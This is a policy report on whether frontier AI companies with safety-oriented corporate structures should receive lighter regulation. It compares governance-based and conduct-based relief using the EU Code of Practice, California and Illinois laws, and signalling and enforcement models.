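# Should AI Companies Earn Lighter Regulation Through Safety-Oriented Corporate Structure?

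## The proposal and the companies it concerns

Governance-contingent relief is lighter regulation that a government grants a firm because of the firm's ownership, control or internal governance. In AI policy, it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of them have a safety-oriented structure, in which ownership, board seats, trusts or committees are meant to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. For example, a nonprofit chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Under such relief, a regulator would demand less of these two companies than of a rival with an ordinary corporate form. The main alternative is conduct-based relief, which a firm earns by what it does or by passing an outside check, whatever its corporate form.

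McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), two law professors at the University of Minnesota, made the proposal in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, published in October 2024 on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. They suggested that regulators identify preferred governance structures and loosen or waive some requirements for companies that have them. For example, a jurisdiction that requires AI companies to test their products for safety could give a preferred company more leeway in designing the tests, or review its tests less often. They also list rewards that don't change regulation, such as a preference in government contracts or access to a shared pool of patents, copyrights and trade secrets. In the most restrictive version, a government could allow only companies with a preferred structure to develop AI, perhaps through a federal charter.

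A company might have to change its structure to get the relief. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators who vet a structure could also require improvements, such as a government-appointed director or a board observer. They would limit the government to one or a few board seats, well short of a majority. Employees or AI safety organisations could choose some directors instead.

### The reasons and the warning

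McDonnell and Rozenshtein turn to corporate structure partly because they expect conventional regulation of AI to work poorly. Regulators know less than the companies they oversee, and the gap may be unusually wide in a field this new. Industry may capture the regulator, and developers can move research abroad. Governments that want AI for military use may be unwilling to restrain it. If outside rules are weak, a company's internal incentives matter more, and a company whose directors do not answer to investors might restrain itself.

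This reasoning has a gap, because a regulator that lacks the expertise to judge a safety test may also be unable to judge whether an unusual board works, and a company that can capture a regulator over testing rules can also lobby it over the list of preferred structures. Still, reading a corporate charter is easier than evaluating a frontier model, so the proposal at least moves the regulator's work towards something lawyers know how to do.

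Their other reason is competition. One company's caution does little good if its rivals press ahead, because an AI catastrophe would also harm people who aren't customers of the company that caused it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected profit-seeking rivals to raise more money and to lure engineers away with higher pay or faster work. They pointed to Microsoft, which moved to hire OpenAI's leaders within days of their removal in November 2023. Lighter regulation would offset some of this disadvantage and give a company a reason to keep its structure.

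The part about money has not held up well, because a safety-oriented structure evidently does not shut a developer out of the capital markets. In 2024 McDonnell and Rozenshtein called a $6.5 billion funding round for OpenAI one of the largest in history. On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the company's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

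A company that delays a launch for more safety testing falls behind one that doesn't wait, however much money it has raised. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, while each extra week of testing gives its safety researchers more confidence that a launch is safe.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledged that the mixed structures of OpenAI and Anthropic were still unproven, and that the greatest risk of such structures might be that they lull regulators into "a false sense of security". This report calls that danger "false reassurance", meaning that a regulator or the public watches a company less closely because of a status that is not a reliable sign of safety.

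### Who controls an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the senior managers, who hire and direct everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post about the company's structure, lists the ways this arrangement ties directors to investors. Shareholders can remove directors as well as elect them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Nobody else, including customers, neighbours and the general public, has the right to elect, remove or sue a director.

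Investors tend to have even more control over startups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats in return for funding, along with preferred shares that often carry a veto over major decisions. Through the board, these investors can hire and fire senior managers, approve the budget and steer the company towards a sale.

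McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that the business judgment rule, under which courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions, lets safety-minded managers weigh social risks. But in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the governing norm favours shareholders' wealth when safety and profit conflict. Three legal devices weaken this norm, to very different degrees.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and, under Delaware law, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, describes this balancing as a requirement. Two years earlier, Israel told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to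 sue over neglect of the mission. The two descriptions are compatible because the duty exists but the people it should protect cannot enforce it. Its main practical effect is to shield directors from shareholders who object to caution, though shareholders still elect the board. For these reasons, McDonnell and Rozenshtein give the form little credit on its own.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit organisation, rather than investors, has the power to appoint the board of a for-profit company. Investors can still buy a share of the company's profits. The nonprofit itself has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to private individuals. This makes its board less accountable, because the board usually selects its own successors, and no shareholder can vote it out or take it to court if it drifts from its mission or does its job badly.

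A purpose trust achieves a similar result in a different way. In most trusts, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were outside counsel to Anthropic on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees of a purpose trust manage property to achieve a purpose instead. The property in Anthropic's trust is a special class of shares whose value lies in the right to elect directors. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, its founding documents have to name someone who may hold the trustees to the purpose. Anthropic's trust agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but again not the public. Israel pointed out a further limit in the TIME interview: directors whom the trust elects still owe fiduciary duties to stockholders.

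### The five companies in late 2026

The leading American developers now divide as follows.

- OpenAI's business is a PBC, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- Anthropic is a publicly traded Delaware PBC in which, as Zinner reports from the final prospectus, a purpose trust elects four of the seven directors.
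- Google DeepMind is a for-profit business inside Google, in the classification of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety.
- Meta is an ordinary for-profit company, again by the Future of Life Institute's account.
- xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation; SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) states that Elon Musk can decide the election of its whole board.

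OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still described itself as in control of the business. The Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the new structure took effect, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special Class N share would let the Foundation keep controlling the board even if it sold its entire stake.

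At Anthropic, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not, in a general vote. The seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they can fill those seats on their own. Musk has even more voting power at SpaceX, which has traded publicly since June. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, puts his share of the votes at about 84 percent.

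### Four premises

The case for governance-contingent relief rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. A safety-oriented structure makes a firm safer, or reveals that the firm is safer already.
2. Regulators can verify the structure.
3. The prospect of relief draws firms into real adoption and not imitation.
4. What the public loses in scrutiny is worth less than what it gains.

The premise about safety combines two claims: that a company's structure causes safer decisions, and that it reveals which companies already cared about safety. If the structure causes safer decisions, a regulator should welcome any company's adopting it, whatever the motive. If it only reveals which companies already cared, rewarding it attracts companies that do not, and the structure no longer distinguishes between them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mostly mean the causal claim. Their best evidence comes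 from foundation-owned businesses, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social conduct, but it tends to be favourable. None of this evidence comes from an industry in which a company can lose its lead through a few months' delay. In 2023 Anthropic called its own trust an experiment and said that it was not yet ready to hold the trust out as an example to emulate.

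Verifying a company's structure can be difficult even though lawyers can read its charter, because the same label can cover different arrangements. OpenAI's Class N share secures the Foundation's control of the board, while Anthropic's Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, carry no general vote. Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's listing rules, although a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors and Musk can elect all of SpaceX's. A change in a company's basic legal status can also go unnoticed. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's counterpart of the PBC, in May 2024 and was still claiming it in court a year later. Even an accurate reading of a charter shows only who may elect a director, not what the director will do when a profitable model fails a safety test.

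xAI's record also bears on imitation. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after its incorporation, and dropped the status thirteen months later. If a regulator put the bare PBC form on its preferred list, a company could qualify by amending its charter and change nothing else. That would be paper compliance: a structure that exists as described but does not affect decisions. A regulator could ask for nonprofit control or a trust with a board majority, which investors will not concede lightly. But then few companies may respond. Google's and Meta's shareholders would have to surrender votes they already hold so that a regulator might review some tests less often. The likeliest recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose their structures before anyone offered a reward, and in their case relief could only discourage them from backing out.

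Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much residual scrutiny, meaning inspection and enforcement, a firm still faces after it receives relief. If nearly all scrutiny remains, the public risks little, but the reward is probably too small to change how any company organises itself. A reward large enough to make Google change its structure would mean giving up a good deal of oversight. The form of the reward also matters. A government contract or a patent licence would help a cautious company compete without weakening its safety testing, whereas the relief in McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main example loosens the testing regime itself. That relief would also go to companies they count among the leading AI labs, so regulators would look less often at some of the systems whose failure could do the most harm.

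## What is given and what is asked in return

A law grants governance-contingent relief if it treats one developer more lightly than another only because their ownership, boards or internal rules differ, when both are the same size, build the same models, run the same tests and have the same safety record.

Rules tiered by size fail this test. Illinois's new AI safety act, for example, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill. A developer below that line is exempt because it is small, and it would lose the exemption by growing, whatever its charter looked like. Conduct-based relief also fails, since the two imaginary developers behave identically and would both earn it.

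In certification, an outside body examines a product or a firm and attests that it meets a standard, which might concern safety testing or the firm's board. The legislature decides separately whether certification brings any regulatory relief, and sometimes it brings none.

Licensing differs from relief because a firm without a licence may not operate at all, while a firm that does not get relief can still operate under the ordinary rules. The most restrictive option McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe, in which only companies with a preferred structure may develop AI, is therefore a licence. Their suggestions about government contracts and shared patents are not relief either, because they leave the rules unchanged.

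### Conditions

A government could attach relief to any of the following, listed from the furthest removed from actual harm to the closest.

- **Legal form:** the firm is a PBC, say, or a nonprofit. The tax treatment of charities is the best-known benefit of this type.
- **Control rights:** particular people can elect directors, remove them or veto decisions, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of its board.
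- **Internal procedures:** the firm has a safety committee, or a chief risk officer who reports to the board.
- **Conduct:** the firm tests its models, secures them against theft, reports incidents or submits to an audit.
- **Outcomes:** the firm's models cause few incidents, or perform well on measures of safety.

Regulatory relief is governance-contingent if it depends on legal form, control rights or internal procedures, and conduct-based if it depends on conduct or outcomes. Some real cases involve both. Having a safety committee is a matter of governance, but when the committee reviews a model and delays its launch, that is conduct. Bank supervisors' ratings also combine the two, since they grade a bank's management along with its finances.

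Outcomes are what the public cares about, but they are a weak basis for granting lighter regulation. Catastrophes are rare, so a developer that has never caused one may be careful or merely lucky. Anyone can look up a company's legal form, but it is only distantly related to the decisions the company makes about its models.

### Reliefs

The possible rewards also differ in how much damage a regulator would do by granting them to the wrong firm. The list runs from least to most damaging.

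1. **Less paperwork.** The firm files fewer or shorter reports. A regulator that has misjudged the firm learns of problems late, but it can still ask for the information.
2. **Fewer inspections.** Every rule still binds the firm, but a violation can last longer before anyone outside notices.
3. **A presumption of compliance.** The regulator or a court starts from the assumption that the firm has met its duties, and somebody else has to show otherwise. An unsafe firm can hold off enforcement even after doubts arise.
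4. **A liability shield.** People whom the firm's product injures cannot recover some or all of their losses from the firm. They bear the cost of the regulator's mistake, and the firm has less financial reason to be careful.
5. **Freedom from prior approval.** The firm may release a model without waiting for official consent. An unsafe model can reach the public before any regulator has examined it, and withdrawing the relief afterwards does not undo the release.

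This order is rough, because breadth matters as well as type. A presumption that gives way to any contrary evidence may do less harm than a long break from inspections. Whether a liability shield is better or worse than freedom from prior approval depends on the harm. For a customer who loses money to fraud, the right to sue may be more useful than any prior approval. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so a check before release protects people better than a lawsuit.

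Reliefs can also be more dangerous in combination. Inspections produce much of the evidence that could overturn a presumption of compliance, so a regulator that grants a company both fewer inspections and that presumption makes its own mistakes harder to find. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main example comes close to this combination. The regulator would review a preferred company's safety tests less often, which is a cut in inspections, and give the company more leeway in designing those tests, which is closer to a presumption of compliance because the regulator accepts the company's own view of what an adequate test is.

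### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and more on providers of the most advanced ones. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by thirteen independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Providers that sign the Code receive lighter supervision. The European Commission (2025), which enforces these duties through its AI Office, has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must report the measures it has taken instead and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models so the AI Office can evaluate them. In its published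 answers to questions about the Code, the Commission says signatories benefit from greater predictability and "reduced administrative burden".

During the first year signatories had a more definite advantage. If they had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office promised to assume good faith and not to accuse them of violating the Act. That ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider made under a code of practice, as activeMind.legal's *Article 101* shows. Enforcement began quickly, with the AI Office making its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

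The Code offers less paperwork and probably fewer inspections, the two reliefs on the scale above that do the least harm if they go to the wrong firm. The legal duties and fines stay in place. The promise is also rather loose, because the Commission has said only that providers that don't sign may receive more requests, without committing to a number. Providers can sign or withdraw at any time, so a regulator learns little from a signature alone. The relief depends on whether the provider then does what the Code describes, which makes it conduct-based.

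Corporate structure does not affect who qualifies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. Google gets the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have safety-oriented structures. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

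A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the act the state has passed, would give developers stronger relief for the same kind of commitment. A developer with its own safety protocol would be presumed to have met one of the bill's requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The relief would still depend on what the developer agrees to do rather than on who controls it.

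### From a liability shield to a piece of evidence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a much larger reward: protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, when customers misuse a developer's models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, would have the government authorise private bodies to oversee frontier developers that opt in. A developer would gain the protection if one of these bodies found that it met a heightened standard of care. Several bodies would compete, unlike in schemes that put one self-regulatory organisation in charge of a whole industry.

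The shield covers customers' misuse of a model, such as for fraud or a cyberattack, and does not block civil rights or consumer protection claims. But Ball mainly aims to prevent physical harm and loss of property, which are the harms that tort suits mostly concern. If a private body certified a careless developer, the developer would lose a reason to guard against those harms. Competition among these bodies adds to the risk because developers may prefer the most lenient one, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

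Nearly all the safeguards Ball wants to encourage are actions a developer takes, such as monitoring how people use a model, defending it against manipulation and giving the government access before release. Ball also wants oversight to cover a firm's internal processes, so a private body could treat a strong safety committee as evidence of care. But the developer would earn its shield only by passing the whole check, and a company with an ordinary corporate structure could pass it too.

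California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom sponsored it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The reward shrank and then disappeared over successive versions of the bill, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Under the bill's first 2025 version to deal with AI, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything the claim requires. The developer could therefore have been careless and still won. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The bill's stated purpose was to turn compliance into "a competitive advantage".

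A later 2025 version replaced the defence with something much weaker, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut with contrary evidence. In an ordinary negligence case the plaintiff already has to prove a lack of reasonable care, so the presumption would probably have added little to the certificate's own value as evidence. The version of 5 January 2026 dropped the presumption too and renamed the certifying bodies "independent verification organisations".

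Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). No liability defence or presumption remained in the final text of SB 813. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, but a court can still find the developer liable. Developers do not have to hire a verification organisation, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

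The act therefore creates a way to check developers but offers them no relief for being checked. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how verification organisations apply and what qualifies them. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result.

California's drafters treated an organisation's structure as evidence about the bodies that check AI developers, but did not apply the idea to the developers themselves. The 2025 texts would have required a certifying body to audit its own board composition and funding every year to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The signed act still requires verification organisations to report changes in their governance policies or funding that bear on their independence.

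### Audits with nothing in return

Illinois made safety measures compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to report on their compliance. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones.

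The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the framework to cover the governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them real power. A good report does not earn the company any regulatory relief. The state also could not easily build a relief scheme on these reports as they stand, because developers may redact them before sending them in and, as DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

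US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would make large frontier developers hire an independent verification organisation twice a year to check that they comply with the act and judge whether their safety frameworks and governance policies are adequate. Only the verification organisations would need a licence. The summary of the draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no reward for developers that do well.

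| Measure | What the developer does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signs the Code and keeps to it | Less paperwork, narrower enforcement, credit when the Commission sets fines |
| Ball's proposal | Passes a private body's check | A shield against tort claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, 2025 texts | Has its model certified | An affirmative defence, later a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
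| SB 813, as signed | Hires a verifier if it wishes | Evidence it can use in court |
| Illinois act | Undergoes an audit every year from 2028 | No relief |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Undergoes verification twice a year | No relief in the committee's summary |

None of these measures credits a developer for its ownership or board structure, whether that is a PBC charter, a trust or a controlling nonprofit. The California committee's survey of other auditing bills does not describe an exception. One may exist among the many other AI bills pending in legislatures, but in the main schemes for frontier developers, regulatory relief based on governance is still only an academic proposal.

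One obstacle is that American law imposes few burdens that a regulator could lift. California, New York and Illinois now have similar statutes on frontier AI, and DLA Piper notes that they focus on transparency and reporting and place few substantive limits on developing or deploying models. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main example assumes a jurisdiction that already requires safety tests. Illinois could excuse a preferred company from some of its annual audits, but the state would then be giving up the act's main outside check on whether the rest of the law is working.

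An exemption for companies with a preferred structure would matter more if Congress adopted stronger rules. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a power to block the release of models that fail. Under such a law, the exemption would be worth a great deal to Anthropic. It would also let exempt companies release models without prior approval, which is the form of relief that does the most damage when the regulator has misjudged the company.

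### Regulating the company is not rewarding its structure

Another proposal is further from governance-contingent relief than it sounds. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Many earlier proposals covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this threshold is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold yet could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

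Some risks also aren't tied to any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to guard against such risks. A rule about the properties of models would not cover any of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and whose regulators therefore supervise the whole firm.

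Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of how the company is organised. A developer above that threshold would owe the same duties if it gave up its PBC status or set up a trust to elect its directors.

Those duties could include governance requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, a requirement that developers appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. But this would be a mandate, because it would apply to every covered developer. For companies to earn relief through their governance, a legislature would have to add a further rule excusing some covered companies from duties that bind the rest.

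Entity-based regulation would make such a rule easier to administer, since the regulator would already be collecting information about the whole company. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some developers might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, and they would have regulators and courts look past the corporate paperwork to see who is really in control. A regulator that has to do this could hardly take a company's legal form at face value when deciding whether to excuse it.

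## Why a structure might deserve credit: signals, commitments and the threat of losing status

A regulator might credit a company's structure for any of three reasons. The structure may be a signal that the company was already careful when it adopted the structure. It may be a commitment that binds a company that is careful now but could face temptation later. Or it may earn the company a status that it fears losing, which gives the regulator leverage over its behaviour. A structure can do one of these things without doing the others. For example, if a company sincerely sets up a safety board that its managers can abolish next year, the board is a decent signal of care but does little to bind the company.

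### Signals

The economic theory of signals began with hiring. An employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so it looks at what it can observe, such as education. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can sort applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing from it.

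Spence's numerical example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. An amount of education y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker skips the education only if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive worker gets it only if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker perfectly.

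The same reasoning gives a separating condition for regulatory relief. If the relief is worth B to a company, adopting the structure must cost a safe firm (one that would be careful anyway) no more than B and an unsafe firm more than B.

Legal fees are much the same for both companies, so any difference in cost must come from the decisions the structure might block. A board that can stop a release costs a company little if it would have delayed the release anyway, but a great deal if it meant to go ahead. A PBC charter alone blocks almost nothing, so it costs both companies about the same and fails the condition however much the regulatory relief is worth.

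Suppose adoption costs a safe firm $40 million and an unsafe firm $100 million, and that there are equal numbers of each.

| Value of relief (B) | Who adopts | Chance that an adopter is safe |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nobody | No adopters |
| $60 million | Safe firms only | 100% |
| $120 million | Everyone | 50% |

Doubling the relief from $60 million to $120 million attracts no additional safe firms but attracts all the unsafe ones. A regulator would have to keep the relief between $40 million and $100 million without knowing either figure. It would also have to resist raising the relief to bring in a company like Google, for which changing structure would be expensive however careful its managers are.

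Regulatory relief has another weakness as a reward for signalling. Spence's employer pays the same wage to everyone with the required education, but relief from safety reviews is worth more to a company that expects to fail them. If the relief in the example is worth $60 million to a safe firm and $110 million to an unsafe one, both adopt the structure, even though it costs the unsafe firm far more. A government contract is closer to a wage because its value doesn't depend on whether the company expects to fail safety reviews.

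Real companies don't fall into two groups with identical costs, so adoption would blur the line between them well before everyone joined. Suppose half of all developers are safe, and 80 percent of the safe ones and 40 percent of the unsafe ones adopt a structure. Out of 100 developers, 40 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones adopt it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an adopter is safe:

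P(safe | adopts) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3

The regulator has learned something from the structure, because it would otherwise have put the chance that the firm is safe at one in two. If more generous relief leads 95 percent of safe firms and 70 percent of unsafe ones to adopt the structure, that chance drops to about 58 percent. If all firms adopt it, the chance is back to one in two.

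A two-in-three chance that a company is safe is already weak grounds for scrutinizing it less. A third of the companies under lighter rules would be unsafe, so the policy is worthwhile only if the harm from easing rules for an unsafe company is less than twice the benefit of easing them for a safe one. That is hard to believe when the rule being eased is a review that might catch a dangerous model.

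A regulator would also struggle to find out what the percentages are. Spence's employer hires people, sees how they perform and corrects its beliefs before the next round. But serious AI accidents are rare and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could go on trusting a worthless signal for years. Spence shows that this can happen even in a large market. In one version of the model, everyone gets the education because the employer would assume anyone without it was less productive, and the requirement persists although it conveys no information.

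A developer also has few options between a bare PBC charter and giving outsiders a majority of the board. Spence describes a similar problem in his education example. If workers could get only one unit of education or three, no signal would work, because one unit would not separate the groups and three would leave the productive workers worse off.

It also matters when a company adopted its structure. Spence separates signals, which a person can alter, from "indices", which a person can't, and counts someone's past record among the indices. A structure adopted before anyone offered relief is a little like a past record, since the company can't have adopted it for the relief. On that view, a regulator can learn more from the original choices of OpenAI and Anthropic than from any rival's conversion after a scheme begins. But their founders may have had other motives, such as recruiting staff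 who worried about safety. And once relief is available, a company that has stopped caring about safety still has a reason to keep the structure.

### Commitments

A careful company can become careless when its founders leave, its money runs short or a rival releases the kind of model it had been holding back. A commitment guards against this by taking some choices away in advance. In *Responsive Regulation*, a book about how governments enforce rules on business, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) compare a commitment to an army burning the bridges behind it. An enemy that knows the army can't retreat expects a hard fight. They were describing a regulator that gives up its discretion to be lenient, but a developer can bind itself in the same way.

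The value of a safety-oriented structure depends on who can undo it and at what cost. Suppose managers can dismantle a safety board at a cost of $50 million in fees, delay and bad publicity. The board might stop them from taking a shortcut worth $20 million, but it won't stop them from releasing a model worth $2 billion. The board is therefore least able to restrain managers when they have the most to gain from ignoring it, which is also when the public most needs its protection.

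The commitment is stronger if someone who doesn't share in the $2 billion has to consent, because the company then can't proceed simply by accepting the consequences. This is why the amendment rules in Anthropic's charter matter as much as the trust's right to elect directors, and why xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation deserve so little credit as a commitment.

People can undo a corporate structure without amending the charter. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within a week. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount that the directors who had voted against him eventually left, and have no doubt that many of OpenAI's leading researchers would have followed him if he had stayed at Microsoft. Using the board's authority could therefore have emptied the company. To judge whether a structure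 binds a company, a regulator would have to look at the staff and investors who could leave, as well as the charter.

Relief can strengthen a commitment. If abolishing its trust would cost a company $30 million a year in relief, the company has more reason to keep the trust, whether or not it was safe to begin with. This is probably the best argument for tying relief to governance, because the regulator doesn't have to sort good companies from bad. The threat of losing relief also makes the structure a better signal, since an unsafe firm can no longer adopt it, collect the relief for a while and then drop it at no cost. But the relief has to be large compared with the profit from dropping the structure, and a few saved reports or inspections are unlikely to matter much next to what a successful frontier model could earn.

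Making a structure harder to undo also makes it harder to remove trustees who serve themselves or misunderstand their mission. A regulator that required an unbreakable trust would be relying on future trustees as well as the current ones.

### Harrington's two groups

A regulator has leverage over a company when the company fears losing something. Analyses usually start with a company that cares only about profit. Under the standard condition in Heyes (1998), such a company obeys a rule only if c ≤ pF, where c is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that the regulator detects a violation and F is the fine.

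Companies often seem to comply with regulations even when violating them would cost less. In *Regulatory Dealing*, Heyes and Rickman describe this puzzle for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which rarely pursued the violations it saw. Firms still complied a significant part of the time, even though the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation, which *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes in full and then tests. The regulator divides firms into a "good" group, with rare inspections and low fines, and a "bad" group, with frequent inspections and high fines. If inspectors catch a firm in the good group violating the rules, the regulator moves it to the bad group. The firm gets a chance to return if inspectors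 later find it complying.

For a firm in the bad group, compliance costs c. If it violates, inspectors catch it with probability p. It then pays the fine F and also misses the chance of promotion that an inspection would have brought if it had complied. Call the value of that lost chance L. Violating costs p(F + L) on average, so the firm complies if:

c ≤ p(F + L)

In one version of Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars. Firms in the bad group faced a 50 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 300 for violating. The average fine was therefore 150, so a firm that ignored the future would have violated. In the good group, the chance of inspection was 20 percent and the fine was 50, for an average of 10. When a bad-group firm that passed inspection had a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group, failing inspection also meant losing a chance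 of promotion worth about 225. That raised the average cost of violating to about 262, more than the cost of complying. When the chance of return was 10 percent, promotion was too unlikely to matter much, and a firm did better by violating in both groups.

Economists call this enforcement leverage, meaning that the regulator gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce. But the extra compliance occurs in the bad group, which Cason and Gangadharan call ironic. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, firms with high costs never do, and those in between comply only in the bad group. This happens because compliance costs the same in both groups, so a firm that always complies loses nothing by moving to the bad one. In Harrington's model, good status is valuable only because it makes cheating cheaper.

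Fewer inspections alone therefore won't keep a favoured company honest. The status also has to include something of value to a company that intends to comply, such as less paperwork or quicker decisions, so that L is positive for that company.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, each of whom made 61 choices to comply or violate. Violations rose with the cost of compliance and fell when the chance of returning to the good group was higher, as Harrington predicted, but people responded less sharply than the model predicts. In the version described above, with the 90 percent chance of return, the model predicts no compliance in the good group and full compliance in the bad one. The actual compliance rates were 11 percent and 63 percent.

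### What the status has to be worth

The same inequality gives a rough test for a favoured AI developer. Here L is the value of the status the developer would lose if the regulator caught it breaking a safety rule. Suppose compliance costs 10, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the fine is 20. With no status to lose, the developer would pay an average of 4 per violation, which is less than the cost of complying, so it violates. With a status to lose, it complies if 10 ≤ 0.2 × (20 + L), which requires L to be at least 30.

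If the relief halves inspections and the chance of detection falls to 0.1 as a result, L must be at least 80. This concession makes the status more valuable but also makes violations harder to catch, so compliance may fall.

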